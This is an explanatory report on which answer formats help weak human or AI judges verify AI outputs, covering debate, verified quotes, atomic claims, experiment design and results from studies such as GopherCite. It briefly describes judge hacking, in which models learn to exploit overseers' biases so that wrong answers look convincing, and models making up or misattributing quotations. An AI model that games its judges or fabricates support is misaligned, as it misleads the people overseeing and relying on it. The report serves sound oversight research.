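# Which output formats help weak judges verify AI answers: the comparative evidence

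## What a weak judge is and what an output format can change

In research on AI oversight, a weak judge is a person or model that must accept or reject an answer while having less knowledge, skill, time or access to the source than the system that produced it. Examples include a patient reading a chatbot's advice about two drugs and a small language model (a program that reads and produces text) that a company uses to check a larger model's work. An output format is the form in which the judge receives the answer and its support, such as a bare sentence or the same sentence with quotations beneath it. The format can change whether the judge discovers that an answer is right or wrong, but not the answer's correctness.

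The wider field is called scalable oversight. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the problem of supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans.

### Four ways to be weak

Some judges are weak only because they lack the source. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) creates this weakness on purpose for some questions by letting the AI systems that argue read an article the judge can't see. Such a judge would usually do well with the text, so it helps to show the judge the relevant passage, with some assurance that it is genuine.

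More text does little for a judge who lacks the skill to evaluate it. In the mathematics and logic questions that Kenton and colleagues also use, the judge sees everything the stronger model sees and may still fail to tell a sound derivation from a broken one. It could help to cut the work into pieces small enough to check, or to find some by-product of the solution that is easier to check than the solution was to find. But Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a solution. Someone who does not know the rules of chess cannot check a line of play, even when it is split into small steps.

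A judge can also be weak because it has little time. For *QuALITY*, a set of reading-comprehension questions on long stories and articles, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) let some people read the whole text and gave others 40 seconds with it, plus five more to choose an answer. The hurried readers had the source and presumably the skill, but they needed to know where to look. A longer explanation leaves a judge like this less time to check the source, and one that takes 40 seconds to read uses up all the time for the text.

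A smaller model acting as judge can read a long document quickly and does not tire, so it is rarely short of time, but it may lack the skill to follow a stronger model's reasoning. Kenton and colleagues use weaker models as stand-ins for human judges. They suspect that ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions directly than for judging an argument between two other models. Support that a program can confirm, such as a quotation or a calculation, suits this kind of judge because the program does part of the checking.

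Real judges have a mix of these weaknesses. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues recruited people who had not read the story and gave them 90 seconds with it. The mix affects whether a result from one setting applies to another. A format that helps a reader who lacks the article has only supplied missing text, but Kenton and colleagues expect the long-run gap between people and very capable AI to include reasoning and knowledge as well.

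### The answer, its support and the screen

A judge sees three things together that are easy to confuse. The answer is the claim that the judge must accept or reject. The support is whatever the system offers for that claim, such as quotations, reasoning or a list of steps. The presentation is how the answer and support appear on the screen, including what comes first, what is highlighted and how many clicks it takes to get from a quotation to its source. In Parrish and colleagues' experiment, clicking a text snippet scrolled the story to that passage and highlighted it. Without the link, the snippet would give the same support, but a judge with 90 seconds would have to search the story for it.

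Fok's central argument is that support improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Much of the work on explaining AI has instead aimed to show how the system reached its output. Fok illustrates the difference with a maze. If an AI system says only that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, a person must solve the maze to check the claim. If the system also draws the path, the person only has to follow the line and check that it crosses no walls. This check can confirm that a path exists but cannot rule one out, since there may be a valid path even if the drawn one runs through a wall.

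### One wrong answer in six forms

Pang and colleagues give the example question "What is Russell's greatest fear?" The right option is "Being lost and alone", and one of the wrong ones is "Losing his mind". They do not name the story, but Walton's *To Each His Star* (1952) has a character called Russell whose fears fit. In that story, four escaped convicts drift through space in pressure suits after a shipwreck. Old Dunbar leads them towards a star where he promises paradise. Russell thinks Dunbar is mad and kills him, and the survivors then separate, each heading for his own star.

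Suppose an AI system gives the wrong answer to a judge who has not read the story. The quotations below are Walton's, and the rest is illustrative. The bare answer comes first.

> Losing his mind.

The judge can check only whether this answer sounds likely, and it does for a man adrift in space. Beyond that, she can only follow a general policy of believing or ignoring the AI. A prose explanation gives her more to check.

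More than anything, Russell dreads losing his mind. He is lost in deep space and doubts from the start that the men can stay sane, and in Dunbar he sees what a broken mind looks like.

She can now look for a gap or a contradiction, but she won't find one. She must take it on trust that Russell ever had these doubts. She must also trust the phrase "more than anything", which the whole answer depends on. Fok calls cases like this, in which a credible reason accompanies a bad answer, "plausible but wrong".

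Verified quotes deal with part of the problem. A verified quote is one that a program has matched word for word to the source and marked as matched.

> Losing his mind. "Russell didn't think they could remain sane in all this blackness much longer." (Matched.) "We'll all be crazier than you are". (Matched.)

The judge no longer has to trust that the quoted words are in the story, but she still has to trust the choice of which words to quote. Elsewhere Walton has Russell picture himself "Going crazy because he was alone." A program would match "Going crazy" as readily as all six words, though the shorter quotation favours one answer and the full one favours the other. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, guaranteed to their raters that quoted text came from the web page, but warned them that it might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

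With retrieved passages, the judge sees whole paragraphs under the answer, for example those found by a search for madness and fear. In one of them Russell thinks about leaving the group: "A little while out here alone and I'd be nuttier than old Dunbar". She can read the lines around each mention of madness and see that solitude would cause it, which gives her reason to doubt the wrong answer. But she has more to read, and she has to trust the search to find the relevant passages. In the last lines of Russell's part of the story, he is sure that he will never make it alone. Those lines don't mention madness, so a search on that theme could easily miss them.

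The system could instead split its case into atomic claims, short statements with one checkable fact each.

> 1. Russell is adrift in space after a shipwreck.
> 2. Russell doubts that the men can stay sane.
> 3. Russell believes that Dunbar is mad.
> 4. Russell's greatest fear is losing his mind.

A judge who can read the text can check these claims one at a time and identify the one that fails, which researchers call error localization. Without the text, she has four assertions and no evidence. Claims 1 to 3 are true. Claim 4 restates the answer, and no single line of the story settles it, so a judge who has confirmed the first three may trust it more than she should. She also has to trust that the list omits nothing important.

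The last format, roughly following Parrish and colleagues, is a pair of short opposing arguments, each with its own snippets.

> The case for the answer "losing his mind" is that Russell doubts the men can "remain sane" and warns Dunbar that the long flight will leave them all "crazier than you are". The case for "being lost and alone" is that Russell stays with the group even though he is sure it is flying the wrong way. He expects solitude to drive him mad, and when the others decide to part, he whispers, "None of us can ever make it alone".

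Here the judge can ask which argument accounts for the other side's evidence. The case for solitude explains the lines about sanity, but the case for madness doesn't explain why Russell stayed. She must still trust that both advocates found the best available evidence and that one of the two answers is right. This arrangement, in which two advocates argue for different answers before a judge, is called debate. In consultancy, a single advocate argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong, and the judge has no opposing argument to compare it with.

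The word "greatest" makes this question harder because the judge has to compare Russell's fears. Fok's second maze poses a similar problem: it has three exits, and the system must say which is nearest. Fok conjectures that a drawn path to one exit would hardly help the judge, who has nothing to compare it with, but that the shortest paths to all three would. Likewise, a quotation about Russell's sanity shows that he has the fear but not how it ranks against his others. By contrast, one sentence from a trusted source would settle where Albert Einstein was born, another of Fok's examples. How easily a judge can check an answer therefore depends on the question as well as the format.

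### Four outcomes

Each judgment ends in one of four ways.

| | The judge accepts | The judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | Right answer accepted | Right answer rejected (a false alarm) |
| The answer is wrong | Wrong answer accepted (a miss) | Wrong answer rejected (a detection) |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the acceptance of right answers is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. Neither means much alone, since a judge who rejects everything detects every error.

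*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts from the psychology of perception to separate two things that can change these rates. Sensitivity is how different flawed and sound work look to the judge, and the criterion is the threshold at which the judge accepts work as sound. A format that makes every answer more convincing shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity, so the judge accepts more right answers and more wrong ones.

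A judge can score higher without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as an invented example shows. A judge sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and accepts 50 of the right and 20 of the wrong. When a fluent explanation accompanies every answer, she accepts 80 of the right and 50 of the wrong. She makes 130 correct judgments either way. But if the system is usually right, so that she sees 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones, the same change in her acceptance rates raises her correct judgments from 112 to 148. Her score rises because she accepts more answers of both kinds and most of them are right, but she also accepts 20 wrong answers instead of 8.

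Studies of human-AI decisions call the two errors over-reliance, which the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice, and under-reliance, which it defines as rejecting correct advice. Jain and colleagues count errors as over-reliance only if people do worse with the AI's help than without it on questions the AI gets wrong. This comparison is useful because some people would have made the same mistake unaided. Fok objects to judging reliance by outcomes. If an adviser is right 99.999% of the time and an unsure person is right 60% of the time, following the adviser is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. The objection is fair when deciding whether to blame the person, but it matters less to someone choosing a format, who wants to know how many errors get through.

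Rejecting a correct answer and accepting an incorrect one are rarely equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) discusses health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, but if she acts on an incorrect one, she may give the wrong dose. If she has nothing decent to fall back on, rejecting a correct answer can do just as much harm.

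The higher aim is complementarity, which means that a person and an AI system together are more accurate than either alone. Fok imagines someone who classifies images with 80% accuracy and gets help from a system that is right only 10% of the time. If the system's explanations let her recognise every correct suggestion, she can accept those and classify the rest herself, and the pair reaches 82%. Even an inaccurate system can therefore improve her accuracy when its correct answers are easy to confirm. A person who accepts whatever an excellent system proposes will also score well, but no better than the system alone.

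### When people cannot fully check the work

Developers train many language models partly on human ratings, which shift the model towards the kinds of answers that people approve. When a rater accepts a wrong answer, training makes similar wrong answers more likely. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can reward output that only looks good, including misleading information. Kenton and colleagues argue that if developers are to keep using human feedback, it has to stay accurate even as AI systems match and then surpass human experts.

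People struggle to keep up with both the volume and the complexity of AI output, according to *LLM Wardens* (2026). "Scalable oversight" can refer to either problem, so some researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight" for supervising systems that outperform human experts.

Carro and colleagues describe the worry that advanced systems may learn during training to exploit people's biases and prior beliefs, which researchers call judge hacking. A format that makes every answer more convincing encourages this, because the model earns approval by filling the format well whether or not the answer is right. A supervisor wants support that a right answer can have and a wrong one cannot, or can have only with great difficulty. A legal path through a maze meets that condition because no system can draw one where none exists, but two genuine quotations about Russell's sanity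 do not, since anyone with the text can find them in a minute.

Checkable output could also help narrow what *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. If each check takes less effort, the same reviewers can cover more of the work. But an organisation may still skip the checks to save money or time.

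## Setting up a test of how checkable a format is

To compare two output formats, a researcher shows judges right and wrong answers in each format and counts how many of the right ones and how many of the wrong ones they accept. The result also depends on which answers the researcher picks and on what the judges know and earn. Some of these choices can make a persuasive format look checkable. Most methods for these tests come from experiments where people take advice from an AI system. Others come from radiology, where researchers compare how well doctors read the same cases with different imaging tests.

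### The unaided baseline

A judge who rejects 60% of wrong answers may have been helped by the format, or she may have been able to reject them without it. To find out which, a researcher needs a group that does the task without help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. One group saw only a photograph and got 46% of the questions right. A second group also saw a simulated AI system's recommendation and got 68% right, and a third saw the recommendation with an explanation and got 74% right. The second group matters as much as the first for comparing formats, because it shows how well people do with the answer alone.

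Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, instead used each participant's first answer as the baseline. Participants classified a hotel review as genuine or fake, saw the AI's classification and could then change their minds. Relative AI reliance is how often participants switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. When the AI highlighted the words behind its classification, AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, while self-reliance barely changed, from 72% to 69%. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, which used an image-classification task with 126 people, explanations with confidence scores raised self-reliance but lowered AI reliance.

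Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. That makes sense for studying influence, but a judge who already shares the AI's wrong belief will still miss the error, so someone choosing a format also needs the overall detection rate. Each rate also rests on only about four reviews per person, because each participant judged 16 reviews, half of them with wrong advice, and was right at first about 55% of the time.

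In 20 of the 22 studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews, people answered before they saw the advice. Answering first may itself improve the second answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who had to commit to a preliminary decision gave more accurate final answers than people in any condition without that step. If real users will see the AI's answer straight away, a separate unaided group is the better baseline.

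### Same content, different format

Buçinca and colleagues compared an explanation showing photographs of four plates that the AI treated as similar with one listing the ingredients it had recognised. The two differ in information as well as layout, so the experiment cannot show which difference helped. To test the format alone, a researcher can write the answer and its support once, tag the parts and have a program arrange them in each format. Each wrong answer should contain the same error in every version.

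Some formats can't be given identical content. A verified quote adds words from the source that a bare answer lacks, and a debate adds a second argument. The researcher can instead add one component at a time. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's advice came either as one combined recommendation or in separate parts, each with or without an explanation, so the effect of explanations could be measured twice. Explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and by 3.8 with separate parts. The gain came from people following right advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

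A correct answer can also have faulty support. If a judge rejects a correct diagnosis because the stated reason is nonsense, she has found a real fault, even though her verdict counts as a false alarm. The researcher should decide beforehand whether judges are assessing the answer alone or the support too.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Natural errors are mistakes that the system makes in ordinary use. They are realistic, but a good system makes few of them, and someone has to identify which answers are wrong. The classifier in the hotel experiment was right 86% of the time, so Schemmer and colleagues picked enough of its mistakes to make half the advice wrong.

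Injected errors are faults that the researcher plants. *EduPanel* (2026) used them to test experts who were checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Because the researcher knows exactly where each planted fault lies, they can also score judges on error localization. But a planted fault may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one. In one of the nutrition questions, the simulated AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which anyone who compared the photographs could see. If all the planted errors follow one recipe, such as a changed number, judges may learn to look for changed numbers without getting any better at finding other faults.

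For adversarial errors, a person or model writes the whole wrong answer to be as convincing as the format allows. Ordinary mistakes often leave a contradiction or odd detail that the judge can notice, but an adversary will remove these. A format's detection rate on natural or planted errors is therefore weak evidence of its detection rate on adversarial ones, and a researcher who mixes sources of error should report the results for each separately.

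### How many answers should be wrong

Testing with equal numbers of right and wrong answers is an efficient way to learn about both. But wrong answers may be much rarer in ordinary use, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, even though they knew the percentage. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because the typical student was wrong about these cells more often than right. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports the same effect in mammography, where readers found cancers when half the cases had one but missed the same cancers when only 1%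 did.

These results concern images and may not apply to reading AI answers. If they do, the detection rate from a test with half the answers wrong will be too high for a system that errs one time in twenty. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, which also caused more false alarms. On a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues reduced misses by raising the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% among the images that came with feedback, while keeping it at 20% among the images that needed labels.

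Practice rounds can change what judges do in the main test, so every group should get the same ones. A reasonable plan is to run the main comparison with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, then repeat it on a smaller scale with a realistic share of errors.

### Assigning judges and limiting their time

A between-subjects design shows each judge one format, as in the hotel experiment with its 200 participants, while a within-subjects design shows each judge several. The within-subjects design needs fewer people because it compares each judge with herself, but what she learns with one format can affect how she does with the next. She may get faster, work out how the AI tends to fail, or become suspicious after one bad mistake. Buçinca and colleagues split their 24 questions into two blocks, one for each kind of explanation, and varied which came first. This spreads practice effects evenly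 over the formats but does not remove them.

A judge should not see the same answer twice within a short time, since she may remember her first verdict. Radiology studies often separate two readings of the same case by at least a month, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. It is easier to divide the answers into two sets. Half the judges see the first set in format X and the second in format Y, and the other half see the sets with the formats swapped.

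A time limit makes sense if real judges have one. Otherwise the researcher can let people work at their own pace and record how long they take. If judges spend two minutes on an answer with an explanation and one minute on a bare answer, the extra minute alone might explain better detection. Adding a group that spends two minutes on the bare answer would show whether it does.

How people spend the time is also informative. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares several ways of showing a model's uncertainty and tracks how often people clicked links and searched the web. With one display, they searched about twice as often when the model was wrong as when it was right (0.34 against 0.16). In the baseline condition, the model's correctness made no significant difference to how much people checked.

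### What judges know and what they earn

A judge who expects one wrong answer in a hundred will read differently from one who expects fifty. If the researcher doesn't tell judges the error rate, some of their mistakes may come from misjudging the AI's accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate this source of loss from failures to tell good advice from bad. Experience with errors also matters, and *Check the box!* cites evidence that people who met system errors during training checked more afterwards. Announcing the error rate removes the guesswork but makes the test less like ordinary use, where nobody knows the rate exactly. Schemmer and colleagues gave their participants two practice reviews with feedback and no accuracy figure. Either announcing or withholding the rate can work if the researcher does the same for every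 format.

Researchers give too little attention to how they pay judges. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI. Bonuses came up in 52 of them, usually for performance, but only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results. A flat bonus for each correct judgment, such as the 12 cents in the hotel experiment, treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If misses do more harm in real use, the bonus scheme should penalise them more. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* finds that rewards can partly offset the tendency to miss rare targets.

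Judges sometimes cannot tell whether an answer is right, and forcing a verdict adds guesses to the data. Letting them abstain helps only if the payment scheme makes abstaining worthwhile. One scheme that Kaur and colleagues describe pays 5 cents for a correct decision and deducts 2 cents for an incorrect one. If abstaining paid nothing, a judge would expect to earn more by answering whenever her chance of being correct was above 2/7, or 29%. When there are only two possible verdicts, the likelier one has at least a 50% chance of being correct, so she should never abstain. A deduction of 20 cents would raise the threshold to 80%. The researcher should report abstentions on right and wrong answers separately. Counting abstentions as rejections makes sense if an expert takes over those cases, but not if the user acts on the answer anyway.

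### What to measure

The basic measures are the detection rate, D, and the acceptance of right answers, S. Both should be calculated from the action that has consequences, because people can notice a fault without changing their decision. The experts in *EduPanel* agreed much less with planted errors than with correct outputs, yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong, compared with 17% when it was right.

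A judge may also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, and D counts that as a success. Error localization therefore needs its own score, the share of wrong answers for which the judge names the faulty step. This score is affected by chance, since a judge who picks at random will find the one false claim in a list of five 20% of the time, and in a list of ten 10% of the time.

The time judges spend on each answer shows how much work a format demands. Confidence calibration measures whether judges are as accurate as they think they are. The researcher asks judges for the probability that each answer is right, groups answers with similar probabilities, and compares each group's average probability with the share of its answers that were right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error, which Epping and colleagues use. The Brier score is the squared difference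 between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge who gives a wrong answer a 90% chance of being right scores 0.81. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a quicker check, which subtracts the number of questions people got right from the number they think they got right.

### Recovering detection from accuracy

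Many studies do not report D and S. Of the 22 in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions and 8 report how often people agreed with the AI. When judges simply accept or reject each answer, these two figures are enough to recover the rest. Let p be the share of answers that are right. Judges are correct when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one, so overall accuracy is

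A = pS + (1 − p)D

They accept the right answers they recognise and the wrong answers they fail to detect, so the acceptance rate is

R = pS + (1 − p)(1 − D)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes S and leaves A − R = (1 − p)(2D − 1). Rearranged, this gives

D = 1/2 + (A − R) / (2(1 − p))

Adding the equations gives S = (A + R − (1 − p)) / (2p). Suppose a paper reports that 80% of the AI's answers were right and that judges were 84% accurate and accepted 88% of answers. Then D = 0.5 − 0.04/0.4 = 0.40, so the judges missed 60% of the errors despite their high accuracy.

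When few answers are wrong, a small error in A − R produces a large error in D. If 10% are wrong, an error of one percentage point in A − R becomes an error of five points in D. The formula also works only if rejecting a wrong answer makes the judge correct, which may not happen when she must then choose among several alternatives. In that case, the formula gives the average of D and the share of wrong answers that she replaces with the right one, so it understates detection.

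An invented example shows why the share of wrong answers matters so much. Format X has an S of 0.95 and a D of 0.40, while format Y has an S of 0.85 and a D of 0.80.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Accuracy with X | Accuracy with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.895 | 0.845 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.825 |

X is 10 points better on right answers and Y is 40 points better on wrong ones, so they tie when right answers are four times as common as wrong ones. A laboratory test with half the answers wrong would therefore favour Y, and a trial with 10% wrong would favour X, even if judges behaved identically in both. Given the research on rare targets, judges would probably behave differently in the two settings.

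Accuracy also gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, judges accept 60 wrong answers with X and 20 with Y. They reject 45 right answers with X and 135 with Y. Choosing Y means accepting 40 fewer wrong answers but rejecting 90 more right ones, so Y is better if accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

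Y might also just make judges stricter. If judges state a probability for each answer, the researcher can apply different cut-offs afterwards and compare D at the same S. The doctors in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* gave both a continuous score and a yes-or-no decision on each case, which allows this analysis. In the statistical model from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), once the false-alarm rate is fixed, only a larger error or more precise evidence can raise detection. In the invented example, if judges' impressions of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, relaxing the cut-off for Y until judges reject only 5% of right answers, as they do with X, would lower D from 0.80 to about 0.59. That is still higher than X's 0.40, so if judges could adjust how strict they are, Y would be the better format at any error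 rate.

### How many judgments are enough

Suppose the researcher wants to tell a D of 0.60 from a D of 0.70. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. The number of judgments of wrong answers for each format is then approximately

n = 7.85 × [D₁(1 − D₁) + D₂(1 − D₂)] / (D₁ − D₂)²

where D₁ and D₂ are the two detection rates and 7.85 follows from the two percentages. Here n is about 350. It rises to about 390 if the rates are 0.45 and 0.55.

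This assumes that judgments are independent, but a suspicious judge will doubt many answers. To correct for this, the researcher multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong answers each judge sees and ρ is the correlation between one judge's judgments. If m is 8 and we guess that ρ is 0.1, n grows to about 600, or 75 judges per format. If half the answers are wrong, each judge reads 16 answers and the two groups make 2,400 judgments in total. If one in ten is wrong, each judge reads 80 and the total is 12,000.

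The answers are a sample too. If all 75 judges see the same eight wrong answers, the result may reflect something peculiar to those eight. Radiologists deal with this by treating both readers and cases as samples from larger populations, and *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* explains how to calculate how many of each are needed. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* used 17 readers and 500 cases, half of them malignant. A test of text formats would do better with dozens of wrong answers, each read by only some of the judges.

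The test also needs enough right answers. Telling an S of 0.90 from an S of 0.80 takes about 200 judgments of right answers per format, before allowing for correlation, and a set in which only one answer in ten is right can easily fall short. If judges accept 18 of 20 right answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, which is too wide a range to rule out a serious false-alarm problem.

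### Tests that favour the wrong format

Asking people which format they prefer is easy, but they may choose the one that is harder to check. In the nutrition experiment, 63% of those who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the ingredient lists, and they also trusted them more. Yet when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% with photographs of similar plates. The difference was less visible in overall accuracy, because three-quarters of the recommendations were right and people did about equally well on those with either format. The 48% does not prove over-reliance, because the unaided group's 46% covers all the questions, not just the ones the AI got wrong.

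Buçinca and colleagues also asked other people to predict what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task, an artificial exercise that stands in for the real decision. These participants were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, and 62% of them preferred the photographs. Predicting the AI's decision requires people to study its explanations, which they can ignore when making their own decisions.

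Thinking aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 people talked through the real decisions, 8 preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them think harder. Asking judges to name the faulty step might also make them think harder, so it is safer to include one group that only accepts or rejects answers.

Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on the AI explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less, so a format that gets people to check the evidence could score badly on trust.

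In some tests, people can score well simply by following the AI. The simulated system in the nutrition experiment was right 75% of the time, so a participant who always agreed with it would have beaten every group's average. The rise from 68% to 74% with explanations could therefore have happened because participants agreed more often, not because they checked better. Guo and colleagues use the better of the AI alone and the person alone as the baseline. They divide the shortfall from ideal performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

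Suppose a judge and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions. The AI is right on 70 and the judge on 30, and the evidence on screen would let an ideal judge get all 100. The real judge follows the AI on 50 questions, and the AI is right on 45 of those. She keeps her own answer on the other 50 and is right on 25, so she gets 70 in total. An ideal judge who could follow the AI only 50 times would get 80. The real judge therefore loses 20 questions because she follows the AI too rarely (reliance loss) and 10 because she follows it on the wrong questions (discrimination loss). A format that persuaded her to follow the AI every time would leave her score at 70.

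## Attaching quotes and citations to a single answer

A citation names the source behind an answer, and a quotation shows some of the source's words. Either can help a judge who lacks the source or has no time to search it. But language models sometimes invent quotations or credit them to the wrong document, so developers use ordinary programs to check that the quotations are genuine.

### How a program checks a quote

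The model puts markers around the quotation and names the document it comes from. A program then searches that document for the same sequence of words, ignoring differences in formatting and punctuation. If the program finds a match, the interface labels the quote as matched and can link to the exact place in the text; otherwise, it labels the quote as unmatched or leaves it out.

Quotes from recent models still need this check. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, gave 26 creative professionals an AI system that quoted from 162 documents about climate storytelling. It produced 1,340 quotes, and the matching program flagged 84 of them as doubtful. The researchers found that 79 of those were wrong. The model had made up 37, credited 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6. The researchers reviewed only the flagged quotes, so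 the number of wrong ones could be higher.

That system also allowed looser matches. An exact match scored 1, a quote that shared most of its words with the source scored between 0.4 and 1, and any score of 0.8 or higher got a green underline. Only an exact match verifies a quote, because a long sentence that has lost the word "not" still shares nearly all its words with the original and could get a green underline while meaning the opposite.

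Developers can also prevent mismatches. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system that allowed the model to produce only text from the retrieved document while it was quoting. Without that restriction, the model copied perfectly about 75% of the time after a short round of training. Xu and colleagues mention a newer project by Zhang, Marone and others (2025) that trains models to quote verbatim from their training data, but they note that incomplete quotes still need manual checking. Training makes accurate copying more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so confirming a particular quote still requires searching the source.

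### What a match proves

A match proves only that the quoted words are in the document. GopherCite's output includes genuine quotes that fail, in several different ways, to support the answer.

Someone asked the system on what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3". It answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted a verse about the pubs running dry. The verse is relevant but contains no date, and raters marked the answer as plausible but unsupported.

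GopherCite was also asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. It answered "burn them" and quoted a description of "a fireman employed to burn outlawed books". The quotation is real and describes firemen doing what the answer claims, but it comes from a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*, and the answer is false. A reader could detect the problem only from the context, and here the page's title was enough.

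Cropping a quote can hide its context. When someone asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a passage that began "Red Bull's slogan is". Without those words, the quote would look like a statement of fact.

The source itself can also be wrong. GopherCite used whatever pages Google Search returned, without trying to filter out unreliable ones. Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of approved sources would solve this, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim of interest. An accurate quote from a reputable source can still mislead if the system leaves out contrary evidence, such as several failed replications of the study it cites.

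### Supported answers that were false

DeepMind's GopherCite, built from a 280-billion-parameter model, drafted many answers to each question and showed the one scored highest by a reward model (a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer). Paid raters then judged whether the answer was plausible (a reasonable reply) and supported (its quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). In the best configurations, 80% of answers to 115 factual questions passed both tests, as did 67% of answers to 121 questions that asked for an explanation.

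The raters' approval depended on what the quoted text said. Menick and colleagues also showed them correct answers from an existing dataset, each with genuine text from a relevant Wikipedia article. When the text was a paragraph that a person had chosen as evidence, the raters approved 83.5% of the answers. When it was the single sentence closest in wording to the question and answer, they approved 51.3%. They approved 19.1% with the article's first sentence and 3.5% with a random sentence. However, the researchers had screened these raters for careful rating and asked them directly whether the text supported the answer.

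Raters who carefully checked whether quotes supported an answer still accepted false answers. The researchers tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of adversarial questions that tempt a model into false answers. Raters who saw the quotes found 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported, but raters who saw the same answers without quotes, next to lists of correct and incorrect ones, found only 22.4% truthful. Even if every truthful answer was among the supported ones, at least 36.9% of all answers were supported but untrue, which is nearly half of the untrue answers.

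This is not quite a detection rate, since the raters' comments suggest that they noticed when a claim was not literally true but approved it anyway because the quote supported it. Everyone who decided whether to accept the answers also saw either quotes or reference answers, so the experiment can't show whether the quotes made people more or less likely to accept errors.

Requiring quotes can make a true answer harder to support than a false one. Probably few web pages state that Red Bull cannot make a person grow wings, so a system with the true answer may have nothing to quote, while a system with the false answer can quote the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues contrast this with the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, which many writers have debunked. GopherCite found an article debunking that myth and answered correctly.

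### Links beside right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links instead of quotes and reported results separately for right and wrong answers. The 308 participants, all US adults, each answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from "Theta", an invented AI system that was wrong half the time. They were not told how accurate it was and were not supposed to search the web themselves.

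The answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both the explanation and the links. Every participant saw each format once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, in random order, with the formats shuffled across questions. The researchers generated the explanations with ChatGPT and took the links from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models. The links were real and relevant, and the linked pages tended to be accurate.

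The first two columns of figures below give the results. The last two are calculated from them, assuming people would behave the same way if Theta were right more often.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy if 50% are right | Accuracy if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
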